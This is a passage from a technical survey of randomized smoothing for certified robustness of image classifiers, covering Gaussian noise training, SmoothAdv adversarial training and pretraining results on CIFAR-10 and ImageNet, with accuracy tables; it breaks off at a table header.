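Image classifiers usually work on data standardized by subtracting each colour channel's dataset mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which is about 0.2 on CIFAR-10. If the noise is added after this step, the certified radius is in standardized units, and a radius of 1.0 is only about 0.2 in pixel values.

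Cohen and colleagues added the noise to the original image and made standardization the first layer of the network, and Salman and colleagues did the same. This layer counts as part of the base classifier, so the theorem applies to distances in the original image.

At a noise level of 0.25, the noise on each colour value already has a larger standard deviation than the colour values themselves have across the dataset. At 1.0, the noise's standard deviation is about five times theirs.

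### Gaussian augmentation

At each training step, Gaussian augmentation adds random noise to every image in the batch and trains the network to predict the original label. Cohen and colleagues took the idea of training with noise from Lecuyer and colleagues, combined it with the common augmentations of random crops and horizontal flips, and trained a separate network for each noise level.

Training on clean images alone fails because noisy copies almost never lie near the original. The density of the noise is highest there, but in 3,072 dimensions the much larger volume farther away outweighs the lower density. At a noise level of 0.25, about 99.9% of the copies lie at a distance between 13.3 and 14.4 from the image. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) still gives the base classifier's lack of robustness to noise as the reason smoothing tends to work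 poorly in practice.

Training with noise also has a more formal justification. Ideally, one would choose the network that maximizes the log of the correct label's vote share, summed over the training images $x_i$ with labels $c_i$:

$$\sum_i \log \mathbb{P}\big(f(x_i+\varepsilon)=c_i\big).$$

Gradient-based training can't do this directly, because each vote is either right or wrong and doesn't change when the weights move slightly. Cohen and colleagues replace each vote with the probability $F_{c_i}$ that the network assigns to the correct label, which does change smoothly. Jensen's inequality, which says that the log of an average is at least the average of the logs, then gives

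$$\sum_i \log \mathbb{E}\big[F_{c_i}(x_i+\varepsilon)\big] \;\ge\; \sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[\log F_{c_i}(x_i+\varepsilon)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the negative of the usual cross-entropy training loss on noisy images, so ordinary training with noise raises a lower bound on an approximation of the desired quantity.

The bound can be loose. Suppose the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on nine noisy copies and 0.01 on a tenth. The negative log of the average probability is 0.11, but the average loss is 0.47, nearly all of it from the tenth copy. Cohen and colleagues suspected that a better objective existed, perhaps one that maximized certified accuracy at a chosen radius.

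They also tested whether the noise in training has to match the noise in the vote. Certified accuracy was lower when they fixed the noise in the vote at 0.5 and trained the base classifier at any other level. Training with too little noise seemed to lower accuracy more than training with too much.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

The table gives the certified accuracy, in percent, that Cohen and colleagues measured on the full test set at each radius.

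| Noise level | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 14 | 8 |
| 1.0 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 17 | 14 |

The same architecture is about 93% accurate when trained and tested on clean images, so even the lowest noise level reduces clean accuracy by about ten percentage points.

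Many of the remaining images get no certificate because CERTIFY abstains on them. Salman and colleagues report abstention rates of 8.0% for the baseline network that was best at radius 0.25 and 29.5% for the one that was best at radii of 1.0 and above. The second rate evidently belongs to noise level 1.0, so at that level the smoothed classifier labels 47% of images correctly, abstains on about 30% and mislabels about 23%.

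Papers often summarize the four networks in a single row, called an upper envelope, that takes the best result at each radius. No single network achieves all of these results. The 61% at radius 0.25 comes from a network with 77% clean accuracy, while the 17% at radius 1.25 comes from one with 47% clean accuracy. Published versions of the envelope differ at large radii.

| Radius | Cohen and colleagues | Salman and colleagues, main results | Salman and colleagues, appendix |
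|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61 | 61 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| 0.75 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 1.0 | 22 | 22 | 23 |
| 1.25 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| 1.5 | 14 | 13 | 14 |
| 1.75 | – | 10 | 12 |
| 2.0 | – | 7 | 10 |
| 2.25 | – | 4 | 8 |

The higher figures are probably closer to the truth. *Robust and Accurate* (2022) lists 14.0% at radius 1.5 and 10.0% at radius 2.0 for what appears to be a noise-trained ResNet-110 at noise level 1.0, in line with the appendix. The version matters most at radius 2.25, where the baseline is either 4% or 8%, so a new method's relative improvement changes by a factor of two. At small radii the versions agree to within a point, but clean accuracy at noise levels 0.12 and 0.25 is two points lower in the appendix than in the original paper. A gain of one or two points over this baseline is therefore weak evidence that a method is better.

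### Comparison with a network built for verification

Before randomized smoothing, the strongest certified L2 defence Cohen and colleagues could find was a 2018 method by Wong, Schmidt, Metzen and Kolter. It trains a network so that a conservative analysis of its layers can prove its predictions robust. Unlike with smoothing, its guarantee has no probability of failure, but the method limits how large the network can be.

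Comparing the two methods could confuse the effect of smoothing with that of a larger network, so Cohen and colleagues ran smoothing twice, once with the small residual network that Wong and colleagues had used and once with a larger one. For Wong and colleagues' method, they took three published networks trained for different perturbation sizes and searched for the largest radius that each network could certify for each test image.

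Smoothing with the larger network had higher certified accuracy than all three at every radius. With the same small network, smoothing still did better except at the smallest radii, so its advantage at most radii doesn't depend on network size. Cohen and colleagues attribute this advantage to the earlier training method, which, according to Wong and colleagues themselves, regularizes the network so strongly that many weights become exactly zero. Smoothing places no such restriction on the base classifier, so the network can use its full capacity.

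For the same experiment, the main text describes the larger network as a 110-layer ResNet, but the appendix lists a 20-layer one. The radii are in different units from those in the tables above, because the networks of Wong and colleagues expected standardized images. Standardizing divides pixel values by 0.225, which makes every distance about 4.4 times as large, so the noise level of 0.6 in this experiment corresponds to 0.135 in pixel values.

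Cohen and colleagues also compared a smoothed ResNet-20 with two other certified defences, and it had higher certified accuracy than both. Those results are less informative because the ResNet-20 was larger than the competing networks.

### Why later researchers kept it

The theorem sets no conditions on the architecture, so researchers could have changed networks at any time, but this would have made training methods harder to compare. If two base classifiers have the same architecture and certification procedure, a difference in certified accuracy must come from how they were trained. For this reason, Salman and colleagues kept the architecture, batch size and learning rate schedule of the earlier work when they introduced adversarial training for smoothed classifiers, "changing as few moving parts as possible in order to enable a direct comparison".

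Even this comparison was not perfectly controlled, because Salman and colleagues changed the number of passes through the CIFAR-10 training set to 150. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) used 90 but otherwise copied the settings of Cohen and colleagues. Some of the difference between the two training methods could come from longer training.

*Curse of Dimensionality* kept the network constant even when comparing certificates at several image resolutions. A smaller image would normally call for a smaller network, but the experiments reduced each image, added the noise, and then enlarged the result to 32 by 32 pixels by repeating pixel values. This allowed every classifier to be a ResNet-110 with the same number of parameters.

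The network was also easy to reuse. Cohen and colleagues released their code and trained models, and Salman and colleagues released theirs along with the logs of every training and certification run. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) still trains a ResNet-110 on the 2019 schedule for its CIFAR-10 experiments, and fine-tunes the published 2019 weights for ten epochs for its ImageNet experiments.

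ResNet-110's small size matters because certification runs the network 100,000 times per image. Cohen and colleagues report 15 seconds per image, or about 6,700 noisy copies per second. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports 14 seconds for 10,000 copies on a newer graphics card, with a base classifier that combines a 50-million-parameter diffusion model, used as a denoiser, and an 87-million-parameter vision transformer. At that speed, certifying the full CIFAR-10 test set with 100,000 copies per image would take about 16 days, compared with 42 hours for ResNet-110.

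ResNet-50 became the equivalent baseline on ImageNet. It has 50 layers, with three in each residual block, and uses 3.8 billion multiplications per image, about 15 times as many as ResNet-110 uses on a CIFAR-10 image. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0, choosing the best noise level for each radius. Certification took 110 seconds per image, so they used a sample of 500 images. Salman and colleagues kept ResNet-50 for the same reasons they kept ResNet-110.

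A fixed network is also useful for testing statistical methods. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) compares a new confidence interval with the Clopper-Pearson bound on a noise-trained ResNet-50. Both use votes from the same network, so any difference in certified accuracy comes from the statistical method.

### The case against a small fixed network

With 1.7 million parameters, ResNet-110 is about 80 times smaller than the combined denoiser and classifier that Sun and colleagues used. Its low certified accuracy therefore reflects its small size as well as the limits of noise training. In the earlier comparison with Wong and colleagues, smoothing likewise did better with the larger network.

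A more serious problem is that methods may rank differently on other networks. Holding the architecture fixed isolates a training method's effect only for that architecture. A method that helps a small network classify noisy images might add little to a large one that already classifies them well, or it might work better with the extra capacity.

*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) reports a result that depended on the network, although for perturbations measured in the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. With a Wide ResNet, which has more filters per layer, uniform noise certified more images than Gaussian or Laplace noise, and improving the architecture seemed to increase this advantage. To find out why, the experimenters applied rotations that mix the pixel values. Rotating the images reduced the advantage, and rotating the noise removed it. They concluded that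 the best noise depends partly on how well it suits the architecture and the data. A conclusion about smoothing can therefore depend on the base classifier's design, though this doesn't show that training methods for L2 robustness change rank in the same way.

A network's depth is also a poor guide to its size. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses a noise-trained ResNet-18 for smoothing on CIFAR-10. In He and colleagues' original design, ResNet-18 has 64 to 512 filters per layer and about 11 million parameters, more than six times as many as ResNet-110. The *Canaries* experiments also use 10,000 noisy copies per image instead of 100,000, so their certified accuracies would not be directly comparable with the 2019 figures even with the same network.

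Other researchers vary the architecture. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) uses several sizes of ResNet, including ResNet-20 and ResNet-110, which has 6.35 times as many parameters. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) proposes a new network design with random components. Sun and colleagues use ResNet-110 only to choose the noise level for each image, and they found that the architecture used for this step had little effect on their results.

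## Adversarial training aimed at the smoothed classifier

Gaussian augmentation trains the base classifier only on images with random noise added. In 2019 Salman and colleagues introduced SmoothAdv, which searches for the small perturbation that most lowers the smoothed classifier's confidence in the correct label, then trains the base classifier on noisy copies of the perturbed image. With the same ResNet-110 and certification procedure, SmoothAdv raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 11 to 16 percentage points at every radius from 0.25 to 2.25.

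### Ordinary adversarial training

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training minimizes the average of the worst loss that an attacker with a limited budget can cause. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as one problem nested inside another:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

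Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $L$ for the loss, $y$ for the correct label and $\rho$ for the attack radius, the maximum size of the attacker's perturbation. Mądry and colleagues measured perturbations in the L-infinity norm, but the formula works for any norm.

The usual method for the inner problem is projected gradient descent (PGD). The gradient of the loss with respect to the image points in the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest. PGD takes a step in that direction, shortens the perturbation if it has become longer than $\rho$, and repeats. For L2 perturbations, Cohen and colleagues write the step as

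$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_\rho\!\left(\delta_t + \eta\,\frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|_2}\right),$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient, $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi_\rho$ scales any vector longer than $\rho$ back to length $\rho$. The method climbs the loss, despite its name, because it descends on the negative loss.

For the outer problem, the training algorithm updates the weights on the perturbed images as if they were ordinary training data. This is justified by Danskin's theorem, which shows that the gradient with respect to the weights at the worst perturbation can be used to lower the worst-case loss. The theorem assumes a smooth network and an exact solution of the inner problem. Neither condition holds in practice, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

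The robustness gained from adversarial training depends on how close PGD comes to the worst perturbation. In one test, PGD was started from 100,000 random points around the same image. The final losses clustered tightly with no outliers, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks won't do much better, although it can't rule out an isolated worse perturbation. A single large step can't replace PGD in training, because networks trained against one-step attacks with a large budget learned to resist those attacks but had no resistance to PGD.

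Measured robustness also depends on the attack. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained a model against a seven-step PGD attack and measured 50.0% accuracy under the same attack, but 45.8% under a twenty-step one. SmoothAdv uses adversarial training only to improve the base classifier, and its robustness guarantee comes from smoothing.

### The SmoothAdv objective

The attack in SmoothAdv has to fool the vote over noisy copies. Votes have no useful gradient, so Salman and colleagues, like Cohen and colleagues in their training objective, replace each vote with $F_y$, the probability that the base classifier assigns to the correct label $y$. The attacker looks for the image

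$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_2 \le \rho} \Big(-\log \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[F_y(x'+\varepsilon)\big]\Big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

This is the usual cross-entropy loss, applied to the average probability over all noisy copies. They found that perturbations that lower this average also make the actual vote pick the wrong class. Sharpening the probabilities towards 0 and 1 would bring them closer to votes, but it would also make the maximum harder to find. They left that experiment to others.

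A similar-looking objective swaps the logarithm and the average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[-\log F_y(x'+\varepsilon)\big].$$

Cohen and colleagues had used this version to attack their own smoothed classifiers, but conceded that it was "not actually the attack objective of interest". The attack looks for a perturbation that fools the base classifier even when noise is added. The smoothed classifier's label depends on the share of noisy copies that are misclassified, and the average of the logarithms can be large even when that share is small.

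The table compares two perturbations in a problem with two classes, using ten noisy copies.

| | Perturbation A | Perturbation B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct label | 0.9 on nine copies, 0.00001 on one | 0.4 on all ten |
| Average probability | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Minus log of the average (SmoothAdv) | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| Average of minus log | 1.25 | 0.92 |
| Votes for the correct label | 9 | 0 |

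Averaging the negative log-probability of the correct label over the noisy copies favours a perturbation that makes this probability tiny on one copy, because that copy's loss is then enormous. But such a perturbation takes only one vote away from the correct label. SmoothAdv favours a perturbation that pushes every copy just past the point where its vote changes.

### Estimating the gradient

Nobody can compute the average over all possible noise vectors exactly, so SmoothAdv draws $m$ of them and puts the sample average in its place:

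$$\nabla_{x'}\left(-\log \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} F_y(x'+\varepsilon_i)\right).$$

By the chain rule, this equals a weighted average of the gradients for the individual copies, with each copy's weight proportional to its $F_y$. A copy that the base classifier already badly misclassifies has almost no weight. For perturbation A above, the tenth copy has a weight of about one in 810,000, so the attack concentrates on the nine copies that are still classified correctly. The other objective gives all ten copies equal weight.

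This estimate converges to the true gradient as $m$ grows, but it is biased, because the expected logarithm of a sample average is lower than the logarithm of the true average. Suppose the base classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on half of the noisy copies and 0.1 on the other half. The true objective is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$, but its estimate averages 1.20 with one sample, 0.95 with two, 0.80 with four and 0.74 with eight.

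With one noise sample, there is nothing to average inside the logarithm, so the two objectives have the same estimate. When Salman and colleagues attacked the noise-trained networks of Cohen and colleagues, SmoothAdv with one sample was weaker than ordinary PGD on the base classifier. It became stronger as they added samples, up to about 128, after which they saw no noticeable improvement.

They also tried an unbiased estimate. The logarithm doesn't change which perturbation is worst, so the attacker can simply minimize the average probability. Stein's lemma, a result about Gaussian averages, gives its gradient as

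$$\nabla_{x'}\,\mathbb{E}\big[F_y(x'+\varepsilon)\big] = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma^2}\,F_y(x'+\varepsilon)\right].$$

The right-hand side contains no gradient of the network, so estimating it requires only the network's outputs. This saves time and memory, and it works even if the outputs are class labels without probabilities. The resulting attack was quite weak, and Salman and colleagues suspect this is because the estimate varies too much from sample to sample.

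The dimensions of the problem support this explanation. At a noise level of 0.25, the vector $\varepsilon/\sigma^2$ has a length of about 222 on a CIFAR-10 image, while the true gradient can't be longer than about 1.6. The random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, so reducing it to the size of the largest possible gradient takes on the order of 10,000 samples.

### The training loop

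SmoothAdv processes each batch of 256 training images as follows.

1. Draw $m$ noise vectors for each image.
2. Start at the clean image and take $T$ attack steps, using the same $m$ noise vectors to estimate the gradient at every step.
3. Add the same $m$ noise vectors to the attacked image, which gives $m$ training inputs with the original label.
4. Update the weights on all of these inputs with the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

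Salman and colleagues reuse the same noise vectors at every PGD step because, intuitively, this stabilizes the attack. New noise would change the function that the attack maximizes at each step. The step size is $2\rho/T$, so the $T$ steps together could cover twice the attack radius.

The attack radius is zero in the first epoch (one pass through the training set), grows linearly over the first ten epochs and then stays constant. Training lasts 150 epochs. The learning rate starts at 0.1 and falls by a factor of ten every 50 epochs.

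They used PGD and a second attack, DDN (decoupled direction and norm), which looks for the closest misclassified image instead of the worst one within a fixed distance. The search covered these settings:

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Noise level σ | 0.12, 0.25, 0.5, 1.0 |
| Attack radius ρ | 0.25, 0.5, 1.0, 2.0 |
| Attack steps T | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
| Noise samples m | 1, 2, 4, 8 |
| Attack | PGD, DDN |

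The attack is used only during training. CERTIFY runs unchanged on the unmodified test images, and the theorem behind it holds however the base classifier was trained. Adversarial training alone provides no guarantee. A weak training attack may make the votes less consistent and the radii smaller, but the certificates are still valid.

Training on attacked images can enlarge the certified radius. Suppose the base classifier's decision boundary near an image is flat, as in the worst case of the theorem's proof, and the noise level is 0.25. If noise training gets 90% of the noisy copies right, the boundary lies 0.32 from the image, which is also the certified radius. Now suppose training reaches the same 90% after an attacker has pushed the image 0.5 towards the boundary. The boundary then lies 0.82 from the original image, so the certified radius is 0.82 and the correct label gets 99.95% of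 the original image's votes. Real networks gain less, because they label attacked images less reliably.

### Results on CIFAR-10

For both methods, the table reports the best network at each radius, so the results are upper envelopes. The clean accuracy and abstention rate at each radius are from that same network. All figures are percentages.

| Radius | Certified, noise-trained | Certified, SmoothAdv | Clean, noise-trained | Clean, SmoothAdv | Abstention, noise-trained | Abstention, SmoothAdv |
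|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61 | 73 | 77 | 85 | 8.0 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 43 | 58 | 66 | 76 | 15.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.75 | 32 | 48 | 66 | 75 | 15.2 | 3.0 |
| 1.0 | 22 | 38 | 47 | 57 | 29.5 | 5.8 |
| 1.25 | 17 | 33 | 47 | 53 | 29.5 | 4.7 |
| 1.5 | 13 | 29 | 47 | 53 | 29.5 | 4.7 |
| 1.75 | 10 | 24 | 47 | 53 | 29.5 | 4.3 |
| 2.0 | 7 | 18 | 47 | 44 | 29.5 | 13.2 |
| 2.25 | 4 | 16 | 47 | 44 | 29.5 | 13.2 |

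Up to radius 1.75, the best SmoothAdv network uses about half as much noise as the best noise-trained one: 0.12 instead of 0.25 at radius 0.25, 0.25 instead of 0.5 at the next two radii, and 0.5 instead of 1.0 after that. Certifying the same radius with less noise requires a larger majority, which SmoothAdv networks reach more often. The lower noise also explains why their clean accuracy is higher in most rows.

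Part of the drop in abstentions comes from the lower noise, but at equal noise levels the rate still falls from 8.0% to about 3% at 0.25, from 15.2% to between 4% and 6% at 0.5, and from 29.5% to 13.2% at 1.0. Training against the attack makes the base classifier's votes more consistent, whether or not they are right, so fewer abstentions don't necessarily mean more correct labels. At noise level 1.0, the noise-trained network labels 47% of images correctly and about 23% wrongly, while the SmoothAdv network labels 44% correctly and about 43% wrongly.

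Results at the largest radii also need to be compared with a classifier that gives every image the same label, which scores 10% at any radius below the sampling ceiling. At radius 2.25, the noise-trained baseline scores less than this, and SmoothAdv's 16% is only modestly better.

The comparison favours SmoothAdv in one respect, the number of networks to choose from. Salman and colleagues published detailed results for about 350 of the 640 combinations in their grid and chose the best at each radius on the test images, whereas the baseline had only four networks. But random variation on 10,000 images is about half a point, so choosing among many similar networks can explain perhaps a point or two of the sixteen-point gap.

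A separate test suggests that the SmoothAdv networks are more robust in practice, as well as having larger certificates. Salman and colleagues attacked the noise-trained networks with SmoothAdv, using 20 steps and 128 noise samples. Accuracy under this attack is roughly an upper limit on the noise-trained networks' true robustness, since a stronger attack could only lower it. This accuracy was still below the certified accuracy of the SmoothAdv networks.

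### Attacking the base classifier alone

A simpler approach is to use ordinary adversarial training on the base classifier and smooth the result. Salman and colleagues tried this with plain PGD examples and with PGD examples that had Gaussian noise added. They ran both versions and SmoothAdv with two attack steps over the same noise levels and attack radii, and SmoothAdv had noticeably higher certified accuracy.

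The version without noise is at a disadvantage, like any network trained without noisy images. The version with noise is a closer comparison to SmoothAdv, but it computes the attack at the clean image, where the vote almost never samples the base classifier, whereas SmoothAdv computes it at the noisy copies.

This experiment doesn't test the choice of objective, though, because SmoothAdv used only one noise sample here, and with one sample the minus log of the average equals the average of the minus log. The result shows that the attack should take place under noise. None of the comparisons trains a network against the average of the minus log with several samples, so the evidence that the distinction matters comes from attacking networks that were already trained.

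### Attack radius and number of noise samples

Training with a larger attack radius lowers certified accuracy at small radii and raises it at large ones. The table shows certified accuracy in percent at noise level 0.5, with two PGD steps and one noise sample. The "No attack" column gives results for the noise-trained network.

| Certified radius | No attack | Attack radius 0.25 | Attack radius 0.5 | Attack radius 1.0 | Attack radius 2.0 |
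|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 64 | 63 | 57 | 47 |
| 0.25 | 55 | 56 | 55 | 52 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 41 | 46 | 47 | 46 | 41 |
| 0.75 | 32 | 38 | 39 | 41 | 39 |
| 1.0 | 23 | 30 | 30 | 33 | 35 |
| 1.25 | 15 | 23 | 24 | 28 | 31 |
| 1.5 | 9 | 15 | 19 | 23 | 26 |
| 1.75 | 5 | 10 | 14 | 18 | 23 |

With an attack radius of 0.25, the network loses one percentage point of clean accuracy and gains certified accuracy at all other radii. With an attack radius of 2.0, it loses 18 points of clean accuracy but certifies almost half of its correct predictions at radius 1.75, compared with one in thirteen for the noise-trained network.

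The published tables label these networks as PGD in one place and DDN in another. PGD is almost certainly the correct label. PGD uses the whole attack radius, so a radius of 2.0 should lower clean accuracy sharply, as it does here. DDN starts with a perturbation of length 1 and changes the length by 5% per step, so it can't reach a length of 2 in ten steps. In the other set of networks, raising the limit from 1.0 to 2.0 makes little difference, as expected with DDN.

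More noise samples mainly improve accuracy at small radii. The next table is for noise level 0.25, attack radius 1.0 and ten PGD steps.

| Noise samples | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 56 | 51 | 46 |
| 2 | 70 | 61 | 54 | 46 |
| 4 | 72 | 65 | 56 | 48 |
| 8 | 74 | 67 | 57 | 47 |

Salman and colleagues attribute the benefit of more samples to a stronger attack on the smoothed classifier. But the number of samples also sets how many noisy copies of each image the network trains on at each step, which may explain part of the benefit. A stronger attack should help most at large radii, but here clean accuracy rises by 11 points and accuracy at radius 0.75 by only one. Another reason may also be that a single-sample attack fits the perturbation to the exact noisy copy used for training, which is a harder test than the vote requires. Testing a noise-trained network with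 eight copies of each image per step would help separate these effects.

Training sometimes failed completely. Three of the published networks have a certified accuracy of 9% or 10% at every radius below the ceiling, as you would expect from a network that always gives the same label. Mądry and colleagues saw small networks collapse this way under strong attacks, and ResNet-110 is small. But other networks in the grid trained normally under stronger attacks, so random instability in training seems the more likely cause.

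### The cost in clean accuracy and training time

At a fixed noise level, training against a strong attack lowers clean accuracy, as adversarial training often does. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a general account of deep learning theory, gives one possible reason, though no one has proved that it applies to CIFAR-10. On some data distributions, an ordinary classifier reaches high accuracy by combining many weak clues that an attacker can reverse with small changes, so every robust classifier has to ignore those clues and accept lower accuracy.

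Weak attacks don't have this drawback. With an attack radius of 0.25 and eight noise samples, clean accuracy at noise level 0.12 reached 87%, compared with 81% for the noise-trained network in the same tables. These networks also trained for longer and on more noisy copies of each image, which probably explains the gain better than the attack does.

The extra computing time is harder to avoid. For each image, training runs the network forwards and backwards on $m$ noisy copies at each of the $T$ attack steps and again for the weight update, for a total of $m(T+1)$ passes. This ranges from 3 to 88 passes across the settings in the grid, compared with one for Gaussian augmentation. Salman and colleagues report training times from a few hours to a few days on one graphics card. *MACER* (2020), which proposes a training method without an attack, lists 82.92 hours for 150 epochs of SmoothAdv.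 The accuracies it lists for SmoothAdv at noise level 0.25 match those of the network trained with ten steps and eight samples.

Settings that need little compute already bring much of the gain. On ImageNet, Salman and colleagues used one noise sample and either one PGD step or two DDN steps. Certified accuracy rose from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5 and from 19% to 28% at radius 2.0, while the clean accuracy of the best networks at those radii fell by two points. These networks trained for the same 90 epochs as the baseline, so longer training can't explain the improvement, though it might explain part of the improvement on CIFAR-10.

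## Adversarial pretraining on a larger dataset

The SmoothAdv networks described so far learned only from the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Salman and colleagues also tried either pretraining the network on ImageNet32 or adding 500,000 unlabelled images to the training set. Each method raised certified accuracy at radius 0.25 from 73% to 80%, but neither added more than two percentage points at radius 1.0 or beyond.

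### Pretraining against an ordinary attack

Hendrycks and colleagues developed adversarial pretraining to reduce overfitting in adversarial training. With ordinary adversarial training, wide residual networks resisted attacks on 100% of the CIFAR-10 training images but on 45.8% of the test images. Other researchers had speculated that closing this gap would take much more data for the same task, but Hendrycks and colleagues used data from a different task. They adversarially trained a network on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet32, then continued on CIFAR-10 for five epochs. Test accuracy under attack rose to 57.4%, while clean accuracy fell slightly, from 87.3% to 87.1%.

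The 57.4% figure is somewhat too high. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, note that an attack with 1,000 random restarts reduces it to 52.9% on a tenth of the test set.

Two further experiments help explain the gain. In the first, Hendrycks and colleagues removed 153 classes related to CIFAR-10 from ImageNet32 and pretrained a smaller network on the rest. Its accuracy under attack was only 1.04 points lower than with all the classes, so the benefit doesn't depend on seeing more pictures of the same kinds of object. In the second, they adversarially trained only the last layer of the pretrained network on CIFAR-10. This gave 46.6% accuracy under attack, slightly more than training the whole network from scratch, so the features learned on ImageNet32 stay robust on another dataset.

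### The recipe for a smoothed classifier

Salman and colleagues replaced the ordinary attack with SmoothAdv and the wide network with ResNet-110. Their procedure has four steps.

1. Train a ResNet-110 with 1,000 outputs on ImageNet32 for 150 epochs, using SmoothAdv with two PGD steps and one noise sample. The batch size and learning rate schedule are the same as for SmoothAdv on CIFAR-10.
2. Repeat this for every combination of four noise levels (0.12, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0) and four attack radii (0.25, 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0), which gives 16 pretrained networks.
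3. Replace the 1,000-way output layer of each network with a randomly initialized ten-way layer.
4. Train all the weights on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs at a constant learning rate of 0.001. This stage also uses SmoothAdv, with two to ten PGD steps and one to eight noise samples.

The new output layer has only 650 of the network's 1.7 million parameters, so nearly all the weights carry over from pretraining on ImageNet32. Fine-tuning at a low learning rate then changes them gradually.

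Pretraining takes a lot of compute even with such a weak attack. ImageNet32 has about 1.28 million training images, so 150 epochs process 192 million images, compared with 7.5 million on CIFAR-10. At three passes per image, pretraining takes about 576 million passes, while the most compute-intensive SmoothAdv setting on CIFAR-10 takes about 660 million. But each pretrained network can be the starting point for all 20 combinations of attack steps and noise samples in fine-tuning.

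### Self-training on unlabelled images

Carmon and colleagues add images without collecting labels for them. They first train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10 and use its predictions, which are sometimes wrong, as pseudo-labels for the new images. They then train a second network for robustness on both the original and new images. This is useful because ordinary training on CIFAR-10 already produces a classifier that is accurate but not robust.

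Their images come from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. Most of its images fall outside the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so they trained a network to recognise those classes plus an eleventh for everything else. They kept the 50,000 highest-scoring images for each of the ten classes and excluded any that closely resembled a CIFAR-10 test image.

Carmon and colleagues also proved that unlabelled images can be enough in a simple model. It has two classes, whose examples are Gaussian clouds around opposite points $\mu$ and $-\mu$ in $d$ dimensions. If $n_0$ labelled examples are enough for modest ordinary accuracy, robustness to L-infinity perturbations of size $\epsilon$ takes more examples by a factor of roughly

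$$\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}.$$

They showed that the additional examples don't need labels. A classifier trained on $n_0$ labelled examples gives pseudo-labels that are right more often than wrong. Multiplying each new example by its pseudo-label and averaging therefore still gives a vector that points towards $\mu$, while the random noise averages out. Wrong pseudo-labels increase the number of examples needed by only a constant factor, 72 in the proved bounds.

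Salman and colleagues used the same images and pseudo-labels for SmoothAdv. At each training step, they randomly drew either a CIFAR-10 batch or a pseudo-labelled batch, and multiplied the loss on pseudo-labelled batches by 0.1, 0.5 or 1. The attack used two to ten PGD steps and always one noise sample. They combined the two methods by fine-tuning the 16 pretrained networks with self-training for 30 epochs at a learning rate of 0.001.

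### Results at each radius

The table gives certified accuracy in percent for the best network at each radius. The last column is the clean accuracy of the pretrained network in the same row.

| Radius | Noise-trained | SmoothAdv | With pretraining | With self-training | With both | Clean, with pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61 | 73 | 80 | 80 | 81 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 43 | 58 | 62 | 63 | 63 | 81 |
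| 0.75 | 32 | 48 | 52 | 52 | 52 | 74 |
| 1.0 | 22 | 38 | 38 | 40 | 37 | 54 |
| 1.25 | 17 | 33 | 34 | 34 | 33 | 54 |
| 1.5 | 13 | 29 | 30 | 29 | 29 | 54 |
| 1.75 | 10 | 24 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 54 |
| 2.0 | 7 | 18 | 19 | 19 | 18 | 41 |
| 2.25 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 17 | 16 | 41 |

Pretraining adds seven points at radius 0.25 and four at 0.5 and 0.75. From radius 1.0 on, it adds at most one point, which could easily come from choosing the best of several hundred networks on the test images. Salman and colleagues describe the improvement from extra data as consistent, but at radius 1.0 combining both methods is one point worse than SmoothAdv alone. They also report a largest gain of 22 points over the noise-trained baseline, but their table shows at most 20.

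Clean accuracy follows a similar pattern. The best network at radius 0.25 has a clean accuracy of 90% with pretraining and 85% without, and at radius 0.5 the figures are 81% and 76%. At radius 1.0, clean accuracy falls from 57% to 54% with pretraining. The pretrained network at that radius abstains on fewer test images (3.9% instead of 5.8%) but mislabels more of them (about 42% instead of 37%).

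The table understates the benefit of self-training, because the SmoothAdv column includes networks trained with up to eight noise samples per image and the self-training column doesn't. It would be fairer to compare the self-trained networks with the best SmoothAdv networks that used one sample.

| Radius | SmoothAdv, one sample | With self-training | Gain |
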